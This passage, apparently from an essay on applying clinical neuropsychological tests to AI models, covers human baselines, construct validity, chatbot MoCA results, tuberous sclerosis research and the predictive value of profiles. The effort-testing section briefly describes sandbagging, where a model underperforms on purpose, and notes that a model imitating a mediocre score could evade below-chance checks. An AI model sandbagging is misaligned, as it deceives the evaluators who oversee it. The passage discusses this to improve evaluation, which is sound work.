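Testing people is expensive. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 people £15 an hour, and each answered about 18 questions in 53 minutes, for a total of about £5,700, or 74p an answer. At that rate, 30 answers to each of the 19,535 questions that Prunty and colleagues used would cost about £435,000. Thirty people are enough to estimate a rough median, but far too few to locate the 99th percentile. The participants were also drawn from a pool of people experienced in testing AI, so they were not the representative sample that DeepMind wants.

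Some baselines are far smaller. *KidVis* (2026) compares the visual abilities of 20 models with those of three children aged six and seven, who averaged 95 out of 100. Their scores show that the tasks are easy for some children, but three scores are too few to estimate a 5th percentile.

A human baseline also depends on how hard the participants try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose the time and resources the human participants had and how the developers motivated them. If participants do not try hard, the baseline will be too low and the AI system will look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. Uneven effort would also distort the shape of a profile. If participants got bored during a long attention test but enjoyed the reasoning puzzles, the system's attention would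 look better than its reasoning only because the participants tried less hard on the attention test.

### Ceilings and ageing norms

Human norms stop being informative when a system falls outside the human range. All six models in the Wechsler study got the top score for repeating digits and the bottom score for finding missing parts of pictures, so the test could not rank them on either task. The Wechsler digit tasks stop at eight or nine digits, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote versions with up to 1,600. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got every question right on all four of the group's working memory tests.

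They used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference point for the new tests, and accept that evaluators will have to replace both the questions and the reference models periodically. Romero and colleagues call a population of models "very volatile" as a reference. A system that is average among current models in spring could be near the bottom by autumn, even if its answers stayed the same. A percentile among models therefore has to be reported with the date and the list of models compared. Keeping the same reference models for years would stop the drift, but eventually every new system would score far above them.

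Human norms also go out of date, but more slowly. *Attention or memory deficits*, a study of people with HIV in Shanghai, checked whether local people without HIV scored at the average of the published norms before relying on them. AI evaluators could run the same check on a small new sample of people every few years to keep the baseline current. This would not help with a system above the 99th percentile in every faculty, because its profile would be flat and only harder tasks could show where it still fails.

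## Construct validity: whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

A comparison with norms assumes that the test measures the same thing in everyone who takes it, and this assumption can fail even between groups of people. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a short test that doctors use to screen older adults for dementia, and a score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports results for cognitively healthy people from ethnic minorities in the UK. Only 52.5% of them scored in the normal range on the MoCA, but 96.5% passed another screening test, the RUDAS.

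Evidence of construct validity in one group therefore doesn't settle the matter for another. Measurement invariance is the condition that a score means the same in two groups. If two test-takers have equal ability, they should have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. A simple version of the idea is

score = *a* + *b* × ability + error

where *a* and *b* have to be the same in both groups. If *a* is lower for people who speak little English, their scores will be too low, although a doctor could still compare them with one another. If *b* is close to zero in some group, the test says nothing about the ability in that group, and even comparisons within it are worthless.

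### How a test of attention earns its name

Nobody can observe attention directly, so psychologists rely on indirect evidence that a test measures it. In a cancellation test, for example, a person crosses out every target symbol on a crowded page. The scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other attention tests than with vocabulary. Brain damage that disrupts attention should lower them, and it does. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, many patients miss the targets on the left of the page. The scores should also have some link to daily life, such as whether the patient bumps into door frames, but that link is often weak, as it was for the parents' ratings in the 2009 study of TSC.

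Correlations are easy to get for AI, because evaluators can give many models the same tests. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 publicly downloadable models. They sorted the tests into five groups by what they measure in people, such as working memory and social reasoning. If the groups also held for machines, a model's result on one test should be easier to predict from its general level and its results on the rest of the group than from its general level alone. Adding the group results reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could be chance, and 15% of all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of those sizes did at least as well.

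A weak method alone does not explain this result. Hou and colleagues also simulated models whose test scores clustered as strongly as people's do, and the intended grouping ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 simulations. In the real data, two tests of working memory correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in the models. But the difference in overall clustering between people and models was not statistically certain, and the study included none of the leading commercial systems.

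AI models have no equivalent of stroke patients, whose injuries help show which abilities a test measures. Researchers can disable parts of a network on purpose, but none of the studies described here did so. Evidence linking the tests to practical work is also limited. Haznitrama and colleagues paired each of their three clinical tests with a benchmark that should need the same ability. The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, but only six models had both scores. Card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a task-switching benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

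### Dementia screening for chatbots

In December 2024, the *BMJ* published a study in which neurologists gave the MoCA to five chatbots. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, used the same instructions as for patients but typed them instead of speaking. The points each chatbot lost show where the scores came from:

| Chatbot | Score out of 30 | Lost on drawing and joining dots | Lost on recalling five words | Lost on naming its location | Lost elsewhere |
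|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The study concluded that almost all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, although it states that such terms are meant as metaphors. ChatGPT 4 and Claude missed the threshold for a normal score by one point, and both would have reached it if they had not lost two points for failing to name the place and city they were in. Claude replied that this depended on where the user was. That answer would be worrying from a patient, but it is sensible from a program that has not been given its location.

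The drawing tasks test both planning and the ability to produce a picture. In one, the test-taker draws a line joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Claude described the correct path in words but could not draw it, so at least part of its problem was producing the picture. The two Gemini models' failure to recall five words is odder, because the words were probably still in the conversation. Gemini 1.5 found most of them after a hint, which suggests it had access to the words but did not use them.

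High marks are no easier to interpret. Four of the five chatbots did perfectly on a test of sustained attention, in which a doctor reads out a series of letters and the patient taps at every A. But the chatbots got the letters in writing, so they had to find every A in a line of text rather than stay alert.

### Digit span with the digits in view

Digit span shows the problem most clearly. An examiner reads out increasingly long lists of digits, and the person repeats each one. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave this and other parts of the Wechsler adult test to ten models. All ten repeated nine digits, the longest list in the test. Only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do this. Nine of the ten models got the highest possible score for digit span as a whole, at the 99.9th percentile.

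These results provide almost no evidence about working memory, because a person has to remember the digits but a model can copy them from its input. A person with the digits on a card would also get nine right. The researchers acknowledge that turning some tests into prompts gave the models an advantage, because they had access to everything at once. In the formula, *a* is far higher for the models, and *b* may be close to zero.

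In Haznitrama and colleagues' search for hidden tokens, a model always has the history of its moves in its input. When the researchers gave 11 people that history as well, the average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1, so about four-fifths of what people got wrong came from having to remember their moves. Models don't have to do this, yet several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Their difficulty must lie in reading the picture or in using what they have read.

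Repeating digits backwards is a better test of a machine, because the answer does not appear in the input. Gemini Nano, a small model in the 2024 study, was at the 99.6th percentile forwards and the 2nd backwards. Hou and colleagues found a similar split. Their models repeated nine digits forwards correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A single digit span score would average results from two tasks that are much less closely related in machines than in people.

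Very long lists can make even copying difficult. On the lists of up to 1,600 digits that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote for their 2026 study, Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the exact copy from four options 67% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes. The test shows how accurately a model reads a long input, which matters if the model will process invoices, but the limit on human digit span has a different cause. To test something closer to human working memory, an evaluator would have to make the model keep track of information that isn't written anywhere, such as a number it has chosen but not stated, and check whether its later answers are consistent with each other.

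### Deficits that are harder to explain away

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took 51 tests of vision, 29 of them from clinical batteries. The researchers counted a score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults as a deficit. On the 50 tests with suitable norms, GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 deficits and Gemini had 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person should have about one:

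50 × 0.023 ≈ 1.1

The models named ordinary drawings of objects about as well as people did, or better. They were much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or recognising partly covered shapes.

Seeing test items in training can raise a model's score but can hardly lower it, so it does not explain these deficits. It probably does not explain the good scores either, because most of the pictures were new. The researchers scanned some from clinical test batteries that are not available online and generated many others.

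Limits on image input are a more serious possibility. If software shrinks a picture before it reaches the model, the difference between two lines may be lost, as it might be for a person who takes the test without their glasses. The paper cites research that points to a later stage. In the open models studied, the part that encodes the picture kept enough information about position and size, but the part that writes the answer used it poorly. A user who needs two lines compared gets the same wrong answer in either case, but a developer has to know the cause to fix it.

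### Inhibition and card sorting

In the Stroop test, a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. Adults read so automatically that the word gets in the way. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label. When word and label conflicted, the models' error rate rose by 37 percentage points, compared with 5 for people in the original test. This could reflect a severe failure of inhibition, but a model that misunderstood the instructions would make the same mistakes, because the text version offers two colour words and one of them is the answer. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the rise was only 4 points larger than in people, compared with 32 points for the models overall, and the 4-point difference could be chance.

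Go/no-go, another standard test of inhibition, became too easy when it was converted to text. A person presses a key for one colour and has to hold back for another, which is hard because the test demands quick responses. The text version has no time pressure, so a perfect score on it is poor evidence of self-control. None of the nine larger models ever responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so 21% of the time.

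Card sorting keeps more of its validity when given as text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the sorting rule never appears in the history of moves, so a model has to infer it from feedback, as a person does. The ten models they tested did better on card sorting than on the other two clinical tests, and more of them reached the human range.

They also checked whether the same versions of the three tests were hard for both models and people, which comes close to a direct test of invariance. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order of difficulty correlated with the human order at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as people agree with one another. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. The tests may therefore measure roughly the same thing in those two models as in people, and something else in the other eight.

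Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea of card sorting to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The agent has several groups of interchangeable tools, and the group that works reliably changes without warning. The score is the share of calls that go to the reliable group after each change, multiplied together. In one condition with two changes, about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to the reliable group each time, which gives roughly

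0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27

That is a poor score, yet the agent completed the task on every turn because it called other groups alongside the reliable one and so always had a tool that worked. An agent can do this without identifying the reliable group, so neither the low score nor the perfect completion rate shows whether GPT-5.5 detected the change.

### New items and several formats

Human tests are especially vulnerable to contamination, where test items or close copies of them are in a model's training data. Prunty and colleagues point out that these tests are usually short and often published. A model that does well on a story about someone's false belief may be matching it to similar stories instead of working out what the character thinks. In the study by Dayan and colleagues, Gemini recognised one of the figures as a "Navon figure", a large letter made of small ones, which psychologists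 have used since the 1970s.

Evaluators who write new items also have to give them to people. Suppose a model gets 90% on the published items and 70% on new ones. If people get 85% on both sets, the new items are no harder, and familiarity probably explains most of the drop. Without the human results, evaluators couldn't rule out that the new items are harder. Hou and colleagues did not test for contamination, and only the models took their text versions, so some of the differences they found could come from the adaptation.

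Testing an ability in several formats helps show what a low score means. In a 2026 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues created algebra puzzles about balanced scales, 39 in words and 39 in pictures, using the same kind of equations for both.

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% |
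| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% |

An evaluator who used only the picture version of the test might have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at algebra. Its results on the version in words show that it could do the algebra but had trouble with the pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro does equally well on both versions.

Even the way a model gives its answer can matter. Haznitrama and colleagues had models solve text versions of Raven's matrices by choosing from eight options and by writing out the answer. Here is how three of them did:

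| Model | Choosing an option | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first when the same puzzles were presented in a different format. The format also affected people, who got about 81% on the usual picture version but only about 44% on the text version. The models generally did better with text. An evaluator could make either people or models look better at reasoning by choosing which format to use.

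### Measuring what a system achieves

Burnell and colleagues have a more radical reply. Their proposed profiles describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. A system that keeps track of information over time gets credit for memory, whether it uses something like human memory or a searchable file. On this view, it doesn't matter that a machine copies digits that a person has to remember, as long as nobody claims that both use the same process.

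This removes the need for a shared mechanism, but an evaluator still has to justify calling a score "memory". In people, digit span also helps predict how well someone follows spoken directions and does sums in their head, because the same limited capacity affects all three. A machine's perfect digit span supports no such prediction. A profile based on achievement therefore needs evidence that different tests of an ability agree in machines, and that they predict performance on other tasks that need that ability. The results of Hou and colleagues are discouraging about agreement between tests, at least for the models they tested. Burnell and colleagues accept that a test may fail to isolate the ability it targets, and list construct validity as one source of uncertainty in a profile. They also say that researchers still have to show how the abilities relate to real work.

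An AI profile therefore does not require tests to measure the same abilities in machines as in people, and many borrowed tests do not. Evaluators can instead validate each test in machines from scratch, but they then lose much of what made the clinical tests attractive, which was a century of evidence about what the scores mean.

### The model alone or the model with its tools

A test of achievement also has to specify who or what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole product, tools included, partly because companies often don't disclose the parts and an outsider may not be able to separate them. They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever someone gave it better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. When a system looks up historical events on the internet, its score measures how well it searches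 and gives little evidence of what it remembers.

Clinicians routinely let a patient wear glasses for a memory test, because poor eyesight would otherwise lower a score meant to measure memory. They do not let her write down the words she is supposed to remember. An aid is acceptable if it removes an obstacle to the test without doing the thing being tested. Dayan and colleagues applied this rule in early versions of their study, when some chatbots could not process images. They treated those chatbots as visually impaired patients and gave them the version of the MoCA for blind people.

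The same rule works for AI if applied to one ability at a time. A program that converts pictures into text is a fair aid in a test of reasoning but invalidates a test of vision. Notes would invalidate a test of memory but are less of a problem in card sorting, where Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an automatic summary of earlier moves and feedback. The summary seemed to help on the hardest picture version, although the gain could have been due to chance.

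Sometimes a test should allow aids because the evaluator wants to know how well someone performs with them. An occupational therapist who wants to know whether a patient can cook safely at home will let her use her own lists and timers. A company about to buy an AI product should likewise test it with the tools the product will have at work. A profile can include results with and without tools, and the difference shows how much the system depends on them. Comparisons with people have to be just as specific. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort.

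### Effort and best performance

A low score is evidence of a deficit only if the patient was trying. Clinicians check this with tests that look difficult but are easy even for many people with memory problems. In one common type, the patient sees 50 pictures and then picks each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. The chance of getting 17 or fewer by guessing is less than 2%, so a score that low suggests the patient knew the answers and avoided them.

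All three models in the 2025 vision study scored below chance on the same two tests, which involved matching hidden or partly covered shapes. This could happen without faking. If the wrong option superficially resembles the target, a model that relies on that resemblance will do worse than one that guesses. An AI model could in principle underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a below-chance score is weak evidence of it. A sandbagging model could also imitate a mediocre result, which a check for below-chance scores would miss.

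A more ordinary problem is finding the prompt and settings that bring out what a model can do. When Ye added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86. The instruction supplied much of the strategy that the test was meant to detect, so we can't conclude that the first score was too low and the second is the true one. A clinician who gave a patient the same advice before a card-sorting test would be coaching her. The instruction was still informative, because MiMo-V2.5 only went from 0.13 to 0.15 with it, so that model evidently lacked more than the strategy.

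A model can contain information that the usual question fails to bring out. Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers, then compared their confidence in right and wrong answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence in 57% of pairs for models and 71% for people, where 50% is chance. When the researchers instead used the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options, the models' figure was also about 71%. The weakness was in what the models reported, so an evaluator who scored only their statements would have missed the better signal.

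More effort is not always the answer. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in four models, their scores on the multiple-choice text version of Raven's matrices went up. An evaluator who wants the best performance therefore has to try several settings, and that creates a new source of error. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, with a true score of 60%, and that each result has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically come out at

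60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

To avoid reporting luck as ability, the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the score on another.

Clinicians mostly want a patient's best performance because it shows what the brain can still do. For AI, typical performance matters at least as much, since most users will type an ordinary question and never try to word it better. A hospital, for example, needs to know what results its staff will get when they are busy. But a developer deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know the best result a determined user could get.

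## Cause and remedy: what a deficit means in a brain disorder and in a trained model

Once a clinician is satisfied that a low score is real, she wants to know what caused it, because the treatment may depend on the cause. In TSC, the main candidates are overactive growth signals inside brain cells, abnormal brain tissue, and seizures.

### From a faulty gene to a low score

All three result from the same mutation. The TSC1 and TSC2 proteins limit cell growth by restraining mTOR, a signalling pathway that responds to the supply of nutrients, oxygen and energy. When either gene is faulty, mTOR becomes overactive (Gipson and Johnston, 2017, *New insights into the pathogenesis and prevention of tuberous sclerosis-associated neuropsychiatric disorders*). In the brain, this leads to tubers, the patches of abnormal tissue that gave the disorder its name.

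The long-term study by Tye and colleagues supports a chain of causes behind the cognitive problems. Researchers once thought that tubers might explain all of these problems, according to Randell, McNamara and colleagues (2016), in *The use of everolimus in the treatment of neurocognitive problems*. The strongest path in the Tye study's statistical model ran from the type of mutation to the number of tubers, then to the severity of seizures in the first two years of life, and then to IQ in middle childhood and adolescence. Children whose seizures began after their first birthday had an average IQ of 76, compared with 65 for those whose seizures began earlier.

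These are correlations, and a more severe form of the disorder could cause both early seizures and a low IQ. Some people with many tubers also have a normal IQ. A trial is a better test of whether seizures impair cognition. In *Early Treatment with Vigabatrin Does Not Decrease Focal Seizures or Improve Cognition*, Bebin, Peters and colleagues gave 56 infants either vigabatrin, an anti-seizure drug, or a placebo when their brain recordings first looked abnormal. Infantile spasms, a severe kind of seizure, were less common in the vigabatrin group, but the two groups had similar cognitive scores at the age of two. This doesn't rule out harm from seizures, because 19 of the 27 infants on placebo switched to vigabatrin after a median of 44 days. For most of them, the trial compared early treatment with slightly later treatment.

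In 2007, de Vries and Howe proposed that mTOR could impair thinking directly, and that tubers and seizures are neither necessary nor sufficient for the cognitive and psychiatric problems of tuberous sclerosis complex. Vanclooster, Bissell and colleagues (2022) summarise the hypothesis in *The research landscape of tuberous sclerosis complex–associated neuropsychiatric disorders (TAND)*.

A mouse study from the same year, *Cognitive deficits in Tsc1+/- mice in the absence of cerebral lesions* (Goorden, van Woerden and colleagues, 2007), supports the "not necessary" part. The mice had one faulty copy of the Tsc1 gene. They had no lesions on detailed brain scans and no observed spontaneous seizures, but they still did badly on learning tasks that rely on the hippocampus, and their social behaviour was abnormal. An earlier study of rats with a Tsc2 mutation had found no learning deficits in animals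 without lesions or seizures, so the result does not hold for every animal model. The mouse study also doesn't show that lesions and seizures are harmless in people, who usually have both.

One mutation can also produce more than one profile. *Memory processing in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Sultana, Ray and colleagues, 2026) lists a study of mice with one faulty copy of Tsc2 in which the females had trouble remembering objects and the males had trouble remembering other mice.

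### A damaged module or halted development

Conversely, different histories can lead to the same profile. Most of the children in the 2009 attention study failed dual tasks. Some researchers had explained such failures by saying that TSC damages a vulnerable module, a part of the mind that handles two tasks at once. A neuropsychologist might reason this way about an adult who could do two things at once before a stroke but not after.

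De Vries and Watson rejected that reading in *Attention deficits in tuberous sclerosis complex (TSC)* (2008), because TSC affects a mind that is still developing, not a fully developed adult one. They proposed a "conditional" model, in which a later skill can develop only once an earlier one works. Suppose that children first learn to pick out a target, then to stay focused, and then to do two things at once. One child might never learn the first skill, while another might learn all but the last. Both would fail dual tasks, but the first child would need help with a much more basic skill.

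De Vries and Watson gave a battery of attention tests to 20 children with TSC aged 6 to 16, and the scores fitted the conditional model. Only one child had the rival "deterministic" pattern. Another had a mixture of the two, which the researchers attributed to a surgical injury on top of the developmental disorder.

They called the study preliminary, and its results may have another explanation. If dual tasks are simply harder than searching a page, children who fail the search will usually fail the dual task too, whatever order the skills develop in. Testing the same children repeatedly as they grow up would distinguish between the two explanations better than comparing their scores at one age.

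Researchers have had the same argument about developmental disorders in general. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, criticise the assumption that one part of the mind can fail to develop while the rest develops normally. They tested it on small artificial neural networks that learned to read words or form past tenses. Damage before training could have very different effects from damage afterwards, because a network damaged first has to learn with what is left, and its undamaged parts change to compensate.

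Defenders of the modular view replied in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) that no real disorder had been shown to work like this. Another reply, *Commentary on Thomas*, went further than the original article by denying that contrasting deficits prove separate modules even in adults. If that is right, a double dissociation is still a good reason to score two abilities separately, but it is much weaker evidence that each has its own mechanism.

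Clinicians can infer little about the cause of a score from the score itself, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as the child's history, brain scans or the response to treatment.

### Drugs that block mTOR

If overactive mTOR impairs thinking directly, blocking it should help. Two drugs, sirolimus and everolimus, block mTOR, and doctors already use them to shrink some of the growths in TSC. mTOR inhibitors have also reversed learning deficits in mice. In a small early trial without a placebo group, patients' memory and executive function improved, but Randell and colleagues acknowledge that this might only be because the patients had taken the tests before.

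Three placebo-controlled randomised trials of everolimus followed, and each measured success differently. *Everolimus for treatment of tuberous sclerosis complex-associated neuropsychiatric disorders* (Krueger and Sahin, 2017) used a whole battery of tests. *A randomized controlled trial with everolimus for IQ and autism* (Overwater, Rietman and colleagues, 2019) used full-scale IQ as the main outcome. *TRON* (EU Clinical Trials Register, 2021) counted how many people improved by at least one standard deviation on any of five tests of memory and executive function.

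| Trial | Participants | Length | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and Sahin | 47, aged 6 to 21 | 6 months | A whole battery | No significant difference on nearly all measures |
| Overwater and colleagues | 32, aged 4 to 17 | 12 months | Full-scale IQ | 5.6 points lower with everolimus (95% interval: 12.3 lower to 1.0 higher) |
| TRON | 38, all but one of them adults | 6 months | A gain on any of five tests | 87% improved with everolimus, 75% with placebo |

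None of the trials showed that the drug helps, and each outcome measure had a drawback. IQ can miss an improvement in one ability, for the same reasons it can miss a deficit. Overwater and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing specific abilities, and they found no effect on those either. Their confidence interval makes a gain of more than about one IQ point unlikely in children like these, although they enrolled fewer than the 60 they had hoped for.

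A whole battery is less likely to miss something, but it produces chance differences. Krueger and Sahin found two significant differences, one favouring the placebo on a planning test and one favouring everolimus on a measure of social cognition. If a drug did nothing, 40 unrelated measures would still produce two significant differences on average.

Counting a gain on any of five tests seems to suit a disorder in which one person struggles with memory and another with planning. Randell and colleagues, who planned TRON, expected just under 15% of people to improve through practice alone. The actual figure in the placebo group was 75%. A modest chance of improving on each test is enough to produce this. If it was 24%, and the tests were unrelated, the share who improved on at least one would be

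1 − 0.76⁵ = 75%

The same calculation explains why so many healthy people get a low score and why untreated patients appeared to recover here. Their apparent recovery left little room for a drug to do better. The register also lists many secondary results with *p*-values below 0.001, but those tests compare the everolimus group with an expected rate of improvement, not with the placebo group.

A trial could instead choose each person's weakest ability in advance, confirm the weakness with a second test, and measure only that ability. The researchers would then have to combine gains in memory for some people with gains in planning for others. They could also group people with similar problems. Vanclooster and colleagues describe seven clusters of difficulties in data from 453 participants. But one cluster combines memory, attention, dual tasks and executive function, so its score would dilute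 the differences that the 2009 and 2016 studies found.

The failed trials do not refute the mTOR hypothesis, because overactive mTOR may disrupt development so early that blocking it at the age of ten is too late. *Long-term neuropsychologic outcome of pre-emptive mTOR inhibitor treatment in children* (Driedger, Schröter and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test this in 60 infants. Half would start sirolimus before they were four months old and continue until their second birthday. The main outcome is a single cognitive scale at the age of two, so even a clear success would not show whether the children would later manage dual tasks.

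### Where a language model's gaps come from

A language model with a low score has usually not been damaged, and there is no normal course of development for its training to depart from. The simulations by Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith had an undamaged network for comparison. GPT-5 and Gemini have no such reference, because a developer who chose different data or a different design would have built a different model rather than a healthy version of the same one.

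The possible causes also differ. Suppose a model fails to count the cups in a picture. Its training data may have contained few pictures with counts. The software may have shrunk the picture until two cups merged. The network may have encoded the cups accurately but used the information badly when writing the answer, as the research on open models mentioned earlier suggests. Or training may have rewarded a quick, plausible answer over a careful one. More data would help in the first case but would not restore detail lost when the software shrank the picture.

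As in TSC, the score alone is not enough to tell which of these causes is responsible. But developers have a great advantage over clinicians because they can experiment on the system itself. They can enlarge the picture and test the model again, or train two small models that differ only in their data. Goorden and colleagues needed specially bred mice for that kind of comparison, and nobody can do it with a child. Such experiments are rare for the largest models because training is so expensive, and outsiders who can't see the data or the network are not much better placed than a clinician.

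### Retraining for a low score

A developer can also train the model directly on a weak domain. This may improve the ability, or it may only raise the score. For example, a developer whose model failed card sorting could generate a million card-sorting games and train the model on them until it made no mistakes. The model might have learned to notice when any rule changes, or only when the rule in a card game does.

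*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the MMLU study described earlier, reports that the six models did much worse on law questions when they were reworded. It attributes this partly to the models having seen the original questions in training. The developers may not have intended this, but a buyer who relied on the original scores would have overestimated how well these models could answer legal questions.

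People improve with practice too, as the placebo group in TRON did, so clinicians use alternative versions of some tests. A model can practise far more than any patient could and may have mastered the test's format. New questions in the same format are therefore a weaker safeguard for a model than for a person.

A better check is to test the same ability with a task the model has not been trained on. After a developer trains a model on card sorting, the evaluator could give it Ye's test of switching between groups of software tools. If both scores rise, the model has probably become better at switching. If only the card-sorting score rises, the profile should still show a weakness in switching.

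Even when a model hasn't been trained to do well on a particular test, a higher score on that test alone is weak evidence that a whole domain has improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better than Gemini 1.5 Flash on algebra puzzles presented as pictures, but no better at spotting what was missing from a picture. An evaluator who used only the first test could have reported a large improvement in visual ability as a whole.

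### Whether "deficit" is the right word

Clinicians use "deficit" in two senses. The first is statistical and means a score far enough below the norms, which can apply to a machine once the evaluator specifies the norms. The second suggests that an ability that should be present is missing. For example, a stroke patient has lost an ability, and a child with TSC has not developed one that would normally appear.

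That second sense rarely fits a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model that stores nothing between sessions to a person with amnesia, but the person used to form memories and the model was never able to. The missing ability can matter a great deal to someone who needs it, but its absence doesn't mean the model is broken.

The word "deficit" does suit some trained models. GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than its predecessor on a test of answering questions about code, which is a loss in a fairly ordinary sense. If a company advertises that its product remembers past conversations and the product doesn't, the customer can reasonably call that a defect. In most other cases it is safer to write "weakness" or "gap" and name the standard the system falls short of, because "deficit" can lead readers to imagine an injury or illness and look for its cure.

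One reply is that none of this matters to the people who use a profile, because they can act on it without knowing what caused a deficit. Jackson and Coltheart, as summarised by Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, make a similar argument about developmental disorders. They distinguish "what is wrong with the cognitive system right now" from how it came about, and hold that researchers can study the first without the second. A teacher can give a child one instruction at a time whether a module is damaged or development stopped early. Likewise, a company can keep a model away from diagrams without knowing why it misreads them.

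This is a good answer for the teacher and the company, who only have to work around the problem, but less so for a doctor choosing a drug or a developer deciding what to retrain. Even the company needs to know something about what is wrong now. If the model misreads diagrams only because they are too small, the company can enlarge them and still use the model.

Another objection is that the comparison treats people with a disorder as a model for faulty machines. People with TSC are not defective versions of someone else, and their test results are used to get them help at school, at work or from a doctor. An AI profile mostly helps someone decide whether to buy, release or rebuild a product. The risks also differ, since every child in the trial by Overwater and colleagues had at least one adverse event, while a developer can retrain a copy of a model and delete it if the result is worse.

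The objection is a good reason to avoid headlines about chatbots with dementia, which make a joke of an illness and explain nothing about the chatbot. It is a weaker argument against borrowing the method. Psychologists routinely give healthy people separate scores for memory and planning, and doing so implies nothing about the test-taker's worth. The TSC studies are useful because they show what an overall score can miss, and they would show this even if the people in them had been compared only with their siblings.

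## Usefulness: whether profiles improve predictions and decisions

The argument's last premise is that people make better predictions and decisions with a profile than with only the headline score. This is a separate premise because a profile can be accurate without affecting what anyone does.

### What test scores predict in people

Much of the evidence about people comes from schools. *The Relationship Between Executive Functions and Academic Performance in Primary Education*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.365 between executive functions and school performance, so an executive score accounts for about 13% of the variance in performance (0.365² = 0.13). The correlation for working memory alone, which the paper counts as an executive function, is 0.370.

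Among children aged four to six, executive functions correlate with mathematics at 0.35. Early scores in each also predict later scores in the other, but early mathematics predicts later executive functions more strongly than the reverse. A low executive function score may therefore partly result from trouble with schoolwork.

*Early childhood executive function predicts concurrent and later social and behavioral outcomes* (2024) combines 158 studies of executive function at ages three to five, with 144,642 participants. Executive function scores were related to social and behavioural outcomes, but not significantly to health.

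For profiles, it matters more how much these scores add to an IQ. *The relationship between executive function, neurodevelopmental disorder traits, and academic achievement* cites a study of school-age children in which executive function predicted achievement better than IQ did. But even a good predictor can add little if it overlaps with one you already have. Suppose that IQ correlates with school performance at 0.5, executive function correlates with it at 0.365, and the two correlate with each other at 0.4. Together they account for

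(0.5² + 0.365² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.365 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 28%

of the variance. IQ alone accounts for 25%. On a scale like that of an IQ test, the typical error in predicting a child's school performance would fall from 13.0 points to 12.7.

Research on job performance supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More Than g* (1994), Ree, Earles and Teachout studied US Air Force personnel in seven jobs and found that adding specific abilities to g improved predictions only slightly.

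The figures for adults who have had a stroke or a similar brain injury make it possible to compare a profile with an average. These are the correlations between five domain scores and two outcomes, from pooled studies of 2,384 people for daily activities and 1,037 for quality of life:

| Domain | Daily activities | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Visuospatial abilities | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Attention | 0.38 | 0.30 |
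| Language | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Memory | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Executive functions | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Variance explained by all five | 21% | 11% |

Only attention and visuospatial abilities made a significant contribution of their own to predicting daily activities. A plain average of the five scores would probably have done almost as well as the full set. If every pair of domains correlates at 0.5, the average correlates with daily activities at

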